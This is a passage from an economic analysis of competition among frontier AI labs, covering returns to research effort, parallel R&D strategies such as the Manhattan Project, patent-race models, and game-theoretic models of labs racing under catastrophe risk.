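| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 90% interval 0.22–5.77 |

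The US estimate of λ is almost useless because research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974 in the data, which Erdil and colleagues took from Bloom and colleagues. The 67 annual observations are worth only about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. They also could not rule out that λ is 0, which would mean that the measured number of researchers has no effect on productivity growth.

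The four estimates based on authors of papers are weaker still. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years. They began with a wide range of plausible values for λ, centred on 1, and used the average rate to narrow that range. The results still depend heavily on the starting range, so they do not show increasing returns to effort in these fields, even though every central estimate is above 1.

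The best evidence in the table comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They test proposed changes on a shared platform, which provides a daily record of effort. Erdil and colleagues measured output by converting gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, meaning how much less computing the program needs to play equally well. Effort and efficiency moved together much less closely than in the national data, so the researchers could estimate both exponents. At a λ of 0.39, doubling the number of tests multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.31.

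This result is also a reason not to equate λ with wasteful rivalry. Stockfish is one project with public code, so secrecy between competing companies can hardly explain its diminishing returns. A more likely reason is that contributors test the most promising changes first, although they may also repeat some of each other's ideas. The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues note that people may run more tests when they expect faster progress, which could make the estimate either too high or too low. Simply dividing growth rates can mislead too. With the same data, that method gives a ratio of 2.4, nearly three times the 0.82 from the full calculation.

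Older studies generally found diminishing returns. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of the exponent on research inputs that range from 0.10 to 0.85, mostly for the United States and other rich countries. Several are based on patent counts, a doubtful measure of discovery because a change in the law can alter how many patents companies file without changing what they discover. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of many estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns.

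### Firms, industries and countries

An estimate of λ for a whole country may not apply to an AI lab. If one company doubles its research, it may have coordination problems, but it also gains from hiring experienced people other companies trained. If every company in an industry doubles its research, they compete for the same recruits and may duplicate more of each other's work. National figures combine industries with little in common and include the effects of any knowledge that passes between them. The formula for splitting a lab uses the value of λ that applies when a single lab changes size, and none of these studies estimates that value for a frontier AI company.

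Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If the compute included what the team's AI systems use for research, the answer for doubling both would give a direct estimate of λ within a team. For example, an answer of 50% faster progress would imply a λ of 0.58.

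Even a reliable answer from inside a lab would leave out duplication between labs. Measuring that would require comparing what rival labs tried and estimating how fast each could move with more effort. For now, a λ somewhat below 1 is a reasonable assumption for AI research, and the chess result and the older studies make a value as low as 0.4 plausible. The evidence is too weak to choose between 0.4 and 0.8, although five isolated labs would start at 53% of a pooled lab's speed if λ is 0.4 and at 28% if it is 0.8.

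## When independent attempts find an answer sooner

Extra research effort saves more time if it goes into approaches that might work where the existing ones fail. The economist Richard Nelson made this argument about weapons research around 1960, while at RAND, an institute that advised the US Air Force. His colleagues thought the Air Force planned its research too centrally, and that avoiding duplication was not always good.

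### Several prototypes at once

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's 1961 example of developing a new fighter aircraft. The Air Force can't tell how good a design is until it builds and flies a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can pay for several prototypes at once and then finish a good design, or a poor one if none are good.

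| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The second prototype saves time and money. It costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million, less than it costs, so it is worth buying only if time is valuable. If each month saved is worth $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice.

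Scherer objected that Nelson had not considered building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. This plan, shown in the last row of the table, costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer. Building three prototypes at once is better than building up to three in turn only if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000.

The two strategies can also be combined. In one of Scherer's earlier calculations, each project had a 5% chance of success and the planner wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan was to run 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17, stopping as soon as one succeeded. Starting with a few projects saves money if one of them succeeds, because the planner doesn't have to pay for the rest.

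Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel development most clearly when the technical advance is large, planners are very unsure which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. Planners also have to learn enough in the early stages to narrow the choice, or they will still be paying for several approaches when the expensive stages begin. This may be the hardest condition to meet. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 real projects.

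AI research meets Nelson's condition on cost, since a lab can try an idea on a small model for a tiny fraction of the price of a final training run. It is less certain whether the small test is informative. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), some innovations, including the transformer, bring larger efficiency gains as training compute grows. A lab that tests such an idea only on a small model could wrongly drop it.

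### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of parallel development is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium with a high share of a rare isotope, and nobody had produced either in quantity. According to Scherer, the project's leaders at first supported five ways of making bomb material, expecting in May 1942 that each would cost about $100 million, and kept four through to production. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that dropping some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". His letter appears in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011).

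By the spring of 1944, neither of the two main methods of enriching uranium was working well enough. That summer, physicists also concluded that the simpler of their two main bomb designs could not work with plutonium. A small group had been studying the other design, implosion, as a backup. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, moved most of its staff to implosion, and the United States dropped an implosion bomb on Nagasaki in August 1945. Without the backup, the laboratory would have had to start work on implosion in the summer of 1944.

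The enrichment methods turned out to work best together. Engineers passed the uranium through three plants in turn, each using a different method to raise the share of the rare isotope. Nelson's calculation leaves out this benefit, because he assumed that planners would pick one approach and discard the others. As Lenfle points out, managers can also combine approaches or add new ones partway through a project.

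The case supports parallel work when time matters far more than money, as it did in the war. But it is a single famous success, so it cannot show how often parallel projects are worth their cost.

### Five attempts with a 20% chance each

If five labs each have a 20% chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they all use the same approach, and it works either for everyone or for nobody, that chance is only 20%.

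A single lab could try five independent approaches in turn and stop when one worked. It would have the same 67% chance of success and would pay for 3.4 attempts on average instead of five, but it might take five times as long.

Most real attempts are neither independent nor identical, because the researchers share some of their assumptions. Imagine that all five approaches rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, and if it is false, they all fail. Each attempt still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is

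0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%

Five approaches of this kind are worth about as much as 2.8 independent ones. The table also includes a riskier shared assumption, which has a 25% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an 80% chance of working.

| Relation between the attempts | Correlation between any two | At least one success in five attempts | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
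| Independent | 0 | 67% | 89% |
| Shared assumption, 50% likely | 0.25 | 46% | 50% |
| Shared assumption, 25% likely | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| Identical | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Adding labs helps little if they all rely on the same uncertain assumption. In the second row, going from five labs to ten raises the chance of success by only four percentage points, because every lab fails if the assumption is false. An eleventh lab of the same kind would add about 0.1 points, while one that did not rely on the assumption would add about five, even if its own chance of success were only 10%.

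Independent attempts also produce repeated discoveries. If five independent attempts each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 26% chance that two or more succeed. The repeated discovery adds nothing new, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt to cancel. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) therefore argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that a society that wants several attempts at a problem has to tolerate some repeated discoveries.

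### Whether one large lab could do the same

As in the earlier example with two methods, one large lab could run all five attempts at once. It could also stop two teams from choosing the same approach by accident. The Manhattan Project was one organisation under one general, Leslie Groves. Rival labs have an advantage over one large lab with the same money only if separate owners contribute something that a single management cannot.

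Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, suggest that they contribute second chances. Everyone who judges ideas makes mistakes, rejecting some good ideas and accepting some bad ones. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and an idea goes ahead if either accepts it. In a hierarchy, an idea goes ahead only if two levels of management both approve it. If each judge has a probability p of accepting an idea, the chances that it goes ahead are:

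polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p)²

hierarchy: p²

For example, each judge might accept 60% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 are good.

| Who decides | Good ideas accepted, out of 10 | Bad ideas accepted, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels of one organisation | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| One manager | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Two separate firms | 8.4 | 32.4 |

Two firms accept 2.4 more good ideas than one manager, but also 14.4 more bad ones. The extra good ideas outweigh the extra bad ones if the gain from a good idea is more than six times the loss from a bad one. The same threshold applies when comparing two firms with two levels of management.

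AI research probably passes this test in its early stages. A bad idea may waste only a few small experiments, while a good one can make every later model cheaper to train. But if a lab discovers that an idea is bad only after a full training run, it loses far more, and a second level of approval becomes more attractive.

How strictly people judge ideas may also depend on the system they work in. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its decisions and that its rival has already rejected some of the ideas it sees. Sah and Stiglitz show that it therefore sets a higher bar than a manager in a hierarchy would, so two firms may not accept more good ideas than a hierarchy does. In the one case they worked out in full, where a good idea gains as much as a bad one loses, separate firms did better whenever fewer than half of the ideas were good, which is presumably usual in research.

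The Manhattan Project eventually used an enrichment method that the government had first rejected. In 1940, the government's Uranium Committee considered a fourth method, liquid thermal diffusion, and decided that it was not worth pursuing, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, a history from a US Department of Energy office, reports that Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in April 1944. With the other two methods in trouble, Groves had a full-scale plant built quickly, and it became the first of the three stages.

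The Navy kept working on an idea that the main project had rejected, but the resulting plant probably sped up production of the uranium for the first bomb by only about a week.

Two labs whose managers share the same training and read the same papers may reject the same good idea for the same reason, which makes a second lab less valuable as a second chance. A large lab could also create second chances internally by giving several research leaders their own compute and letting each approve experiments without asking the others. Separate ownership still has an advantage that one lab can't easily copy, because no single executive can cancel all the projects at once.

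### Why rivals may choose the same approach

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competition produces too little variety. They start from the premise that society benefits equally whichever lab solves the problem, while each lab wants to be the one that solves it.

Suppose a solution is worth $100 million. One lab is already working on the conventional approach, which has a 50% chance of success. A second lab can pursue the same approach or, at the same cost, try an unrelated one with a 30% chance. If both labs succeed, they split the $100 million.

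If the second lab takes the same conventional approach as the first, the two succeed or fail together, and it can expect 50% of $50 million, or $25 million. The unconventional approach has a 30% chance of success and would then earn the lab $50 million or $100 million with equal probability, for an average of $22.5 million. The second lab therefore chooses the conventional approach, and the chance that anyone finds the solution stays at 50% instead of rising to 65%.

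If the second lab had chosen the unconventional approach, it would have lost $2.5 million, while the first would have gained $17.5 million because it would more often have won alone. The second lab has no reason to count its rival's gain, so it would choose that approach only if the chance of success were above one in three, although society would benefit from any chance of success.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove a more general version of this result for two similar labs competing for one prize, where less conventional projects are more expensive or less likely to succeed. They describe their conclusion as tentative. They also find that competition can push labs to take too much risk when projects are independent. Rival labs could therefore take large risks on very similar projects.

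A lab's incentive to choose the same approach as its rival depends on how much each would earn if both succeeded. If two successful labs in the example undercut each other's prices until each earned only $20 million, the first lab's approach would be worth $10 million to the second lab, and the unconventional approach $18 million. The second lab would then choose the unconventional approach.

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem among academics. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined every rational chemist giving up the phlogiston theory, an old explanation of burning, just after noon on 23 April 1787, because the evidence had begun to favour Lavoisier's theory. Each chemist would be right to believe the better-supported theory, but the community would be more likely to reach the truth eventually if a few people kept working on the other one.

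Ambition can lead those few people to work on the less promising theory. Suppose nine researchers can choose between a theory with a 60% chance of leading to a discovery and one with a 30% chance, and everyone who worked on the successful theory shares the credit equally. If all nine choose the first, each can expect less than 7% of the credit, while anyone who switches can expect 30%. Researchers gain by switching until six are working on the first theory and three on the second, at which point each can expect 10%. Michael Strevens later made a similar case for the priority rule, the custom that the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit.

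The desire for credit or profit therefore leads rivals to try different approaches, but Dasgupta and Maskin's argument implies that those approaches are still too similar. The philosophers' models also assume that researchers know how many others are working on each approach. AI labs keep much of their research secret, so several could pick the same neglected idea, or each could leave it to the others.

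### Whether AI labs try different approaches

OpenAI's early bet on language models built with Google's transformer is the clearest case of one AI lab developing an idea further than its inventors did. Google also built language models and used some in its search engine, but OpenAI was willing to stake much more of its future on them. The case fits Sah and Stiglitz's argument well, though nobody can know whether Google would have made the same bet a year or two later.

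More recently, DeepSeek had much less compute than its American rivals but developed two methods that Epoch AI singles out as signs of good research judgement. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO reduces the computation needed to train a model by trial and error. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes labs towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A lab with much larger training runs loses more if a new method fails, so it may prefer methods it knows will work.

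Even so, many of the most important innovations came from labs with plenty of compute. Epoch AI's examples are modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models, all of which OpenAI and Google developed. Large labs can afford more experiments and higher pay for researchers. These examples suggest that progress doesn't depend on small outsiders, but they don't show that one company would have been enough, since OpenAI and Google were rivals.

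The labs' commercial position seems to encourage them to use the same methods. Several companies with nearly equal models all have paying customers, so matching rivals is very valuable. A lab that uses the common method can expect to keep its place, while one that bases its next model on an unusual method could fall behind. Similarity between the models' answers can't establish whether labs are converging on the same methods.

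Some prominent researchers believe that AI labs are crowding around the same ideas. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that there were more AI companies than ideas. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has accused the industry of herding around language models. Both know the field well, but both also run companies that have to persuade investors to fund a different approach. Neither can see how many unusual ideas the large labs test and abandon in private.

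If they are right, the leading labs resemble the five attempts that rely on a shared assumption. That assumption might be that language models will keep improving with more size and training. The labs' separate experiments would still help them find the best version of that approach. But if the approach stopped working, those experiments would offer little protection, and a small amount of money for a real alternative could be worth more than another large lab doing the same thing.

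New labs with other approaches will test this argument, though the results may take years to interpret. One clear success would show that separate investors can rescue an idea that the large labs passed over. Failures would be much weaker evidence, because even if ten such labs each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 35% chance that all ten failed. DeepSeek is the most convincing success by a newcomer so far, but it improved the common approach instead of replacing it.

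A new lab can also fail for reasons unrelated to its idea. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can fully make up for having a tenth of the compute. A small lab with a good idea may therefore affect the frontier mainly when larger rivals adopt the idea.

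## Whether competition makes labs spend more and move faster

Competition partly determines how much the AI industry spends, though comparisons between one lab and several usually hold the total budget fixed. A lab without rivals can wait for cheaper chips or better evidence, but a lab with rivals may lose customers if it waits. Rivalry could therefore bring in money that nobody would otherwise have spent on AI research. The frontier might then advance faster than under a single lab, even if the labs waste much of the extra money.

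### How a race raises spending

Economists model this situation as a patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole prize. In an early version, Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner, but nobody knows the date in advance. If the prize is worth W at the moment of discovery, a firm that spends x expects this profit:

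W × h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

Here h(x) is the firm's rate of success per year, a is the combined rate of its rivals, and r is the discount rate. The fraction shrinks as a grows, because a rival is more likely to win first.

Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion and the discount rate is 10% a year. A lab that spends $1 billion succeeds at a rate of 0.32 per year, and doubling that rate takes four times the money (a returns exponent of 0.5). Each lab chooses the spending that maximises its own expected profit, given what the others spend. The last two columns show what the same labs would do if they maximised their combined profit.

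| Labs | Spending per lab ($ billion) | Total spending ($ billion) | Expected wait for the discovery (months) | Best total for the labs together ($ billion) | Expected wait at that total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 39 | 0.93 | 39 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2.46 | 17 | 0.80 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 3.79 | 9 | 0.64 | 21 |

With five labs instead of two, each lab spends 38% less, but together they spend 54% more and make the discovery about eight months sooner. In Loury's general result, each rival added to a race of two or more firms reduces what every firm spends but still brings the first discovery forward, provided that firms react only mildly to changes in each other's spending.

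The race is expensive because a lab that spends more gains partly at its rivals' expense. Its spending makes an early discovery more likely, which benefits whoever values the discovery, but it also makes the lab more likely to win, which only moves the prize from one lab to another. Five cooperating labs would spend about a sixth as much as five competing ones and wait a year longer for the discovery. Loury also found that too many firms enter the race, since each joins as long as it expects a profit and ignores how much it reduces the others' chances.

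These conclusions assume that the discovery is worth no more to society than to the winner. If society gained $45 billion from it, 4.5 times the prize, the two competing labs in the example would be spending the right amount. With five labs, the discovery would have to be worth about $120 billion for their spending to be right. If it were worth more than that, the labs would be doing too little research for society, even if the race were wasteful for them.

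Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins. A fast rival is less discouraging in this version, because its win also ends the other firms' spending sooner, and each firm spends more when it has more rivals. If the costs in the example are annual, each lab spends $1.3 billion a year with two labs and $2 billion with five. The expected wait falls from 17 months to 5 months.

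If a rival gets ahead, an AI lab can cut short an experiment, but it must keep paying for data-centre capacity it has contracted for several years. Theory alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a new competitor would make OpenAI or Anthropic spend more. It gives a firmer reason to expect that the industry as a whole would find a given result sooner with another competitor.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, considered a monopolist with no rivals. Such a firm may do too little research, because its customers receive some of the benefit. It may also have little reason to hurry. If its current model earns $6 billion and a better one would earn $10 billion, it gains only $4 billion by replacing it. A lab that expects to lose the whole market if a rival releases the better model first has $10 billion at stake. Competition removes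 this reason for delay, but it can also make research faster than is best for society.

In all three models, one winner takes the only prize, which exaggerates the pressure on today's labs. Several labs have paying customers at the same time, and a lab that falls behind with one AI model can recover with the next.

### Profits taken from rivals and knowledge given to them

Business stealing is the profit that an innovator takes from its competitors without any gain to society, and it encourages too much research. Spillovers, the benefits that other labs get from a discovery, lead to too little research because the lab that pays for the discovery ignores them. Whether competing companies do too much research depends partly on which effect is larger.

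Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated spillovers from the effects of competition among American companies. They used patents to measure how similar two companies' technologies were, and sales in different markets to measure how directly the companies competed. These measures can differ because companies with similar technology may have entirely different customers. Research by companies with similar technology tended to raise a company's productivity and market value, while research by its product rivals lowered its market value. The spillovers were larger. The estimated return on additional research was 55% for society and 21% for the company that paid for it, which suggests that companies were doing too little research.

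Jones and Williams (2000) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, using a model of the whole economy. The model includes four reasons why companies may choose the wrong amount of research. Inventors don't receive all the benefits of their inventions, later researchers build on earlier discoveries, new products take profits from old ones, and researchers duplicate each other's work. With realistic values, companies in the model usually invested too little, except in cases that combined strong duplication with high interest rates. In 1998, Jones and Williams had estimated that the best level of research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. Gilbert, in a survey of research on competition and innovation, also reports that society generally earns more from research than the companies that pay for it do.

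These estimates are averages for the economy, and frontier labs are unusually close rivals in both technology and customers. Both effects should be stronger for them than for most companies, so the averages do not show which is larger in AI. The estimates also count research as beneficial if it raises output or profits, but a discovery that helps to cause a serious accident would have a much lower, possibly negative, return to society.

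### When competition slows innovation

Competition can also reduce what a company earns from innovating. Using data on British companies, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation, measured by patents, was highest in industries with moderate competition and lower where competition was weak or very strong.

They explained this by how close the competitors are. Suppose two labs with equal models earn $4 billion each under mild competition and $1 billion each in a price war, while a lab that is clearly ahead earns $10 billion in either case. Getting ahead is then worth $6 billion under mild competition and $9 billion in a price war, so fiercer competition gives equal labs more reason to innovate. But it gives a lab that is behind and earning nothing less reason to innovate, because catching up is worth $4 billion under mild competition and only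 $1 billion in a price war.

The leading AI labs are closely matched, which suggests that competition still encourages their research. The argument is weaker for a lab that has fallen well behind, since it would have to spend billions to reach a market where several others already sell models of similar quality. Strong competition could drive such labs out, leaving the rest under less pressure. But the evidence for this comes from industries with much smaller research costs, and it doesn't show how many AI labs would be too many.

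In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied a case closer to AI. Intel and AMD were the two main makers of processors for personal computers. The researchers modeled how the companies set prices and invest in research, and how customers decide when to upgrade. They fitted the model to the market's history, then simulated the market without AMD. In the simulation, Intel improved its processors 4.2% faster on its own, but customers were still worse off by $12 billion a year because Intel charged higher prices.

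A monopolist in this market has an incentive to innovate because processors last for years. Once most people own a computer, Intel is competing with the processors it has already sold, and it has to offer something better to sell another. Without AMD, it can also charge more for the improvement. AI companies mostly sell subscriptions and pay-per-use access, so a customer keeps paying even if the model doesn't improve. A lone AI lab would probably feel less pressure from its own past products than Intel did. Still, the case is a counterexample to the idea that removing a rival must slow innovation, and the small size of the effect suggests that competition may change prices much more than the speed of research.

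### A model of three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, with the safety share fixed at 5%. Each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so the returns exponent is again 0.5.

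A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize and receives its profits earlier. Speed also leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab would destroy the future profits of all of them. Each lab will therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% per month. If one rule set the same research share for all the labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because no lab could use a faster schedule to take the prize from another.

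| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The racing speed is an input to this model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and sets κ to match. The calculation shows how much labs would slow down under a common rule if these assumptions were right, but it isn't evidence that real labs would race at this speed. Gan describes the parameters as illustrative.

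The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the assumed danger. In an alternative version where full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, labs under a common rule spend 0.72% of their compute on capability research. According to Gan's timing equation, they would finish in about 48 months instead of 69. In the original version, no value of κ would make labs choose to spend half their compute on research if the full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months.

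The finding that labs race harder when there are more of them also depends on Gan's assumptions about new labs. Each new lab brings its own compute, so an industry with more labs also has more compute. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard stays the same as labs join, provided they all keep the same research share, so each lab is responsible for less of it. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of hazard instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

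In this model, if every lab immediately publishes what it learns about improving capabilities, all of them advance together and none can win the prize by being faster, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real publication would have a weaker effect, because labs would publish late or withhold some results.

Gan does not model duplicated work. Without publication, each lab has to make every discovery itself. With publication, the pace depends on the average of the labs' research shares, so three labs that publish everything advance no faster than one lab with the same research share. If their findings added up without overlap, research input would triple, and at a returns exponent of 0.5 the labs would advance up to 73% faster from a given level of capability. Publication could therefore speed up progress by making research more efficient while weakening the incentive to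 race, but Gan's model includes only the second effect.

### Whether rivals would slow down on their own

In Gan's model, labs always want to go faster than a common rule would allow, but in some other models they sometimes hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety improves at a constant rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, each firm would rather hold back even if its rival kept racing, so racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

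Suppose two equal firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, safety improves at half the racing speed, and the risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. If that risk were above 5% a year, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety. But they could still race if neither expected the other to hold back. Two lab executives have described being in roughly this position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

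That exchange opens an earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, firms advance at a fixed speed and decide only when to stop for good. If they can see each other stop, the frontier goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at the same level. If a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit by the same percentage whatever the firm's own level, these limits are identical, and competition doesn't push the frontier further than a monopolist would. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, however, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

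Secrecy also makes restraint harder in the newer model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it profits more from breaking an understanding to hold back. AI labs can hide their progress this way because they test their most advanced models internally before release.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to holding the industry's budget fixed. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed because the firms shift resources away from safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse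 off.

None of these models explains how rivalry attracts investors' money. Gan gives each lab a growing supply of compute regardless of competition, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost. The older patent-race models explain how much firms spend but leave out most of what is particular to AI. To estimate how much competition adds to the industry's budget, researchers would need to combine both kinds of model and find evidence on what investors would have paid a single lab to do.

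### Changes of lead

Epoch AI counts 17 changes in the top position on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026. Models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that period. The lead had changed again by mid-September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

At least three of the 17 changes involved no rival, because OpenAI replaced its own leading model in December 2024, August 2025 and October 2025. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score, however small. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 in October 2025 by half a point, although the uncertainty range for its score was about ten points wide.

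Frequent changes of lead do not show that the frontier is moving faster. If the top score rises by 12 points in a year, that could be two releases that add six points each or six releases that add two. The second pattern has more changes of lead but the same rate of progress. Frequent changes may mean only that labs release smaller improvements more often, which they have good reason to do when customers can easily switch.

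### Earlier releases

A lab can respond to a rival in days by releasing a model it has already trained. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would bring some releases forward.

It is less clear whether competition sped up a later release, GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, more than three points above GPT-5.1. Altman soon declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 to an earlier date in response to Google. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, and it scored 153.8. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said it had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

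Even if The Verge was right, Google's release can hardly have prompted the research behind GPT-5.2, because OpenAI released that model only 23 days later. At most, Google's release led OpenAI to finish and release the model sooner. Labs can also hold models back for much longer than 23 days. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it about four months later, in April 2025.

Releasing a model earlier advances the public frontier sooner, but it affects the pace of research only indirectly. Earlier revenue can pay for more experiments, and rivals can study the product sooner, but preparing a launch takes time from staff who might otherwise be working on the next model. If a lab releases every model a month earlier than it otherwise would, the public frontier stays a month ahead of where it would have been, whereas faster research would widen that lead with each new model.

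### OpenAI's pauses as a test

OpenAI's pause in training in August and September 2026 might offer a test of how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Gan's model suggests that they would slow down only a little. If one of the three labs cut its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. By Gan's timing equation, they would then finish the takeoff period in about 20 months instead of 18. A common rule would instead delay the frontier by more than four years.

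The pauses are a poor test of this prediction. The labs in Gan's model choose a permanent research share, while a real lab that expects its rival to return within weeks has little reason to change its plans. The cluster of flagship releases in November doesn't show whether the prediction is right either, because each company had presumably begun work on its model well before then. Outsiders would need records of how a rival used its compute before, during and after the pauses to know whether it sped up, slowed down or ignored them.

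Even if a rival clearly continued at full speed, that would not prove that restraint is impossible. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the firm behind it catches up. OpenAI had the top-ranked model in mid-September, so Anthropic or Google would have behaved the same way during the second pause whether they were racing or following this strategy. Their behavior would differ only after they had caught up.

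The labs' public statements moved towards coordination during the same period. In September, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. At the end of the month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop their models.

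### The cost of haste

A lab that delays a model for more safety tests risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many of the harms from an unsafe model would fall on other people, so the lab has too little reason to accept that loss. This pressure affects both releases and research. An earlier release leaves less time to test the finished model, and faster research may produce dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to control them.

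Requiring more safety work would help less if labs remained free to race. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs spend 75% on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the probability would be 4%.

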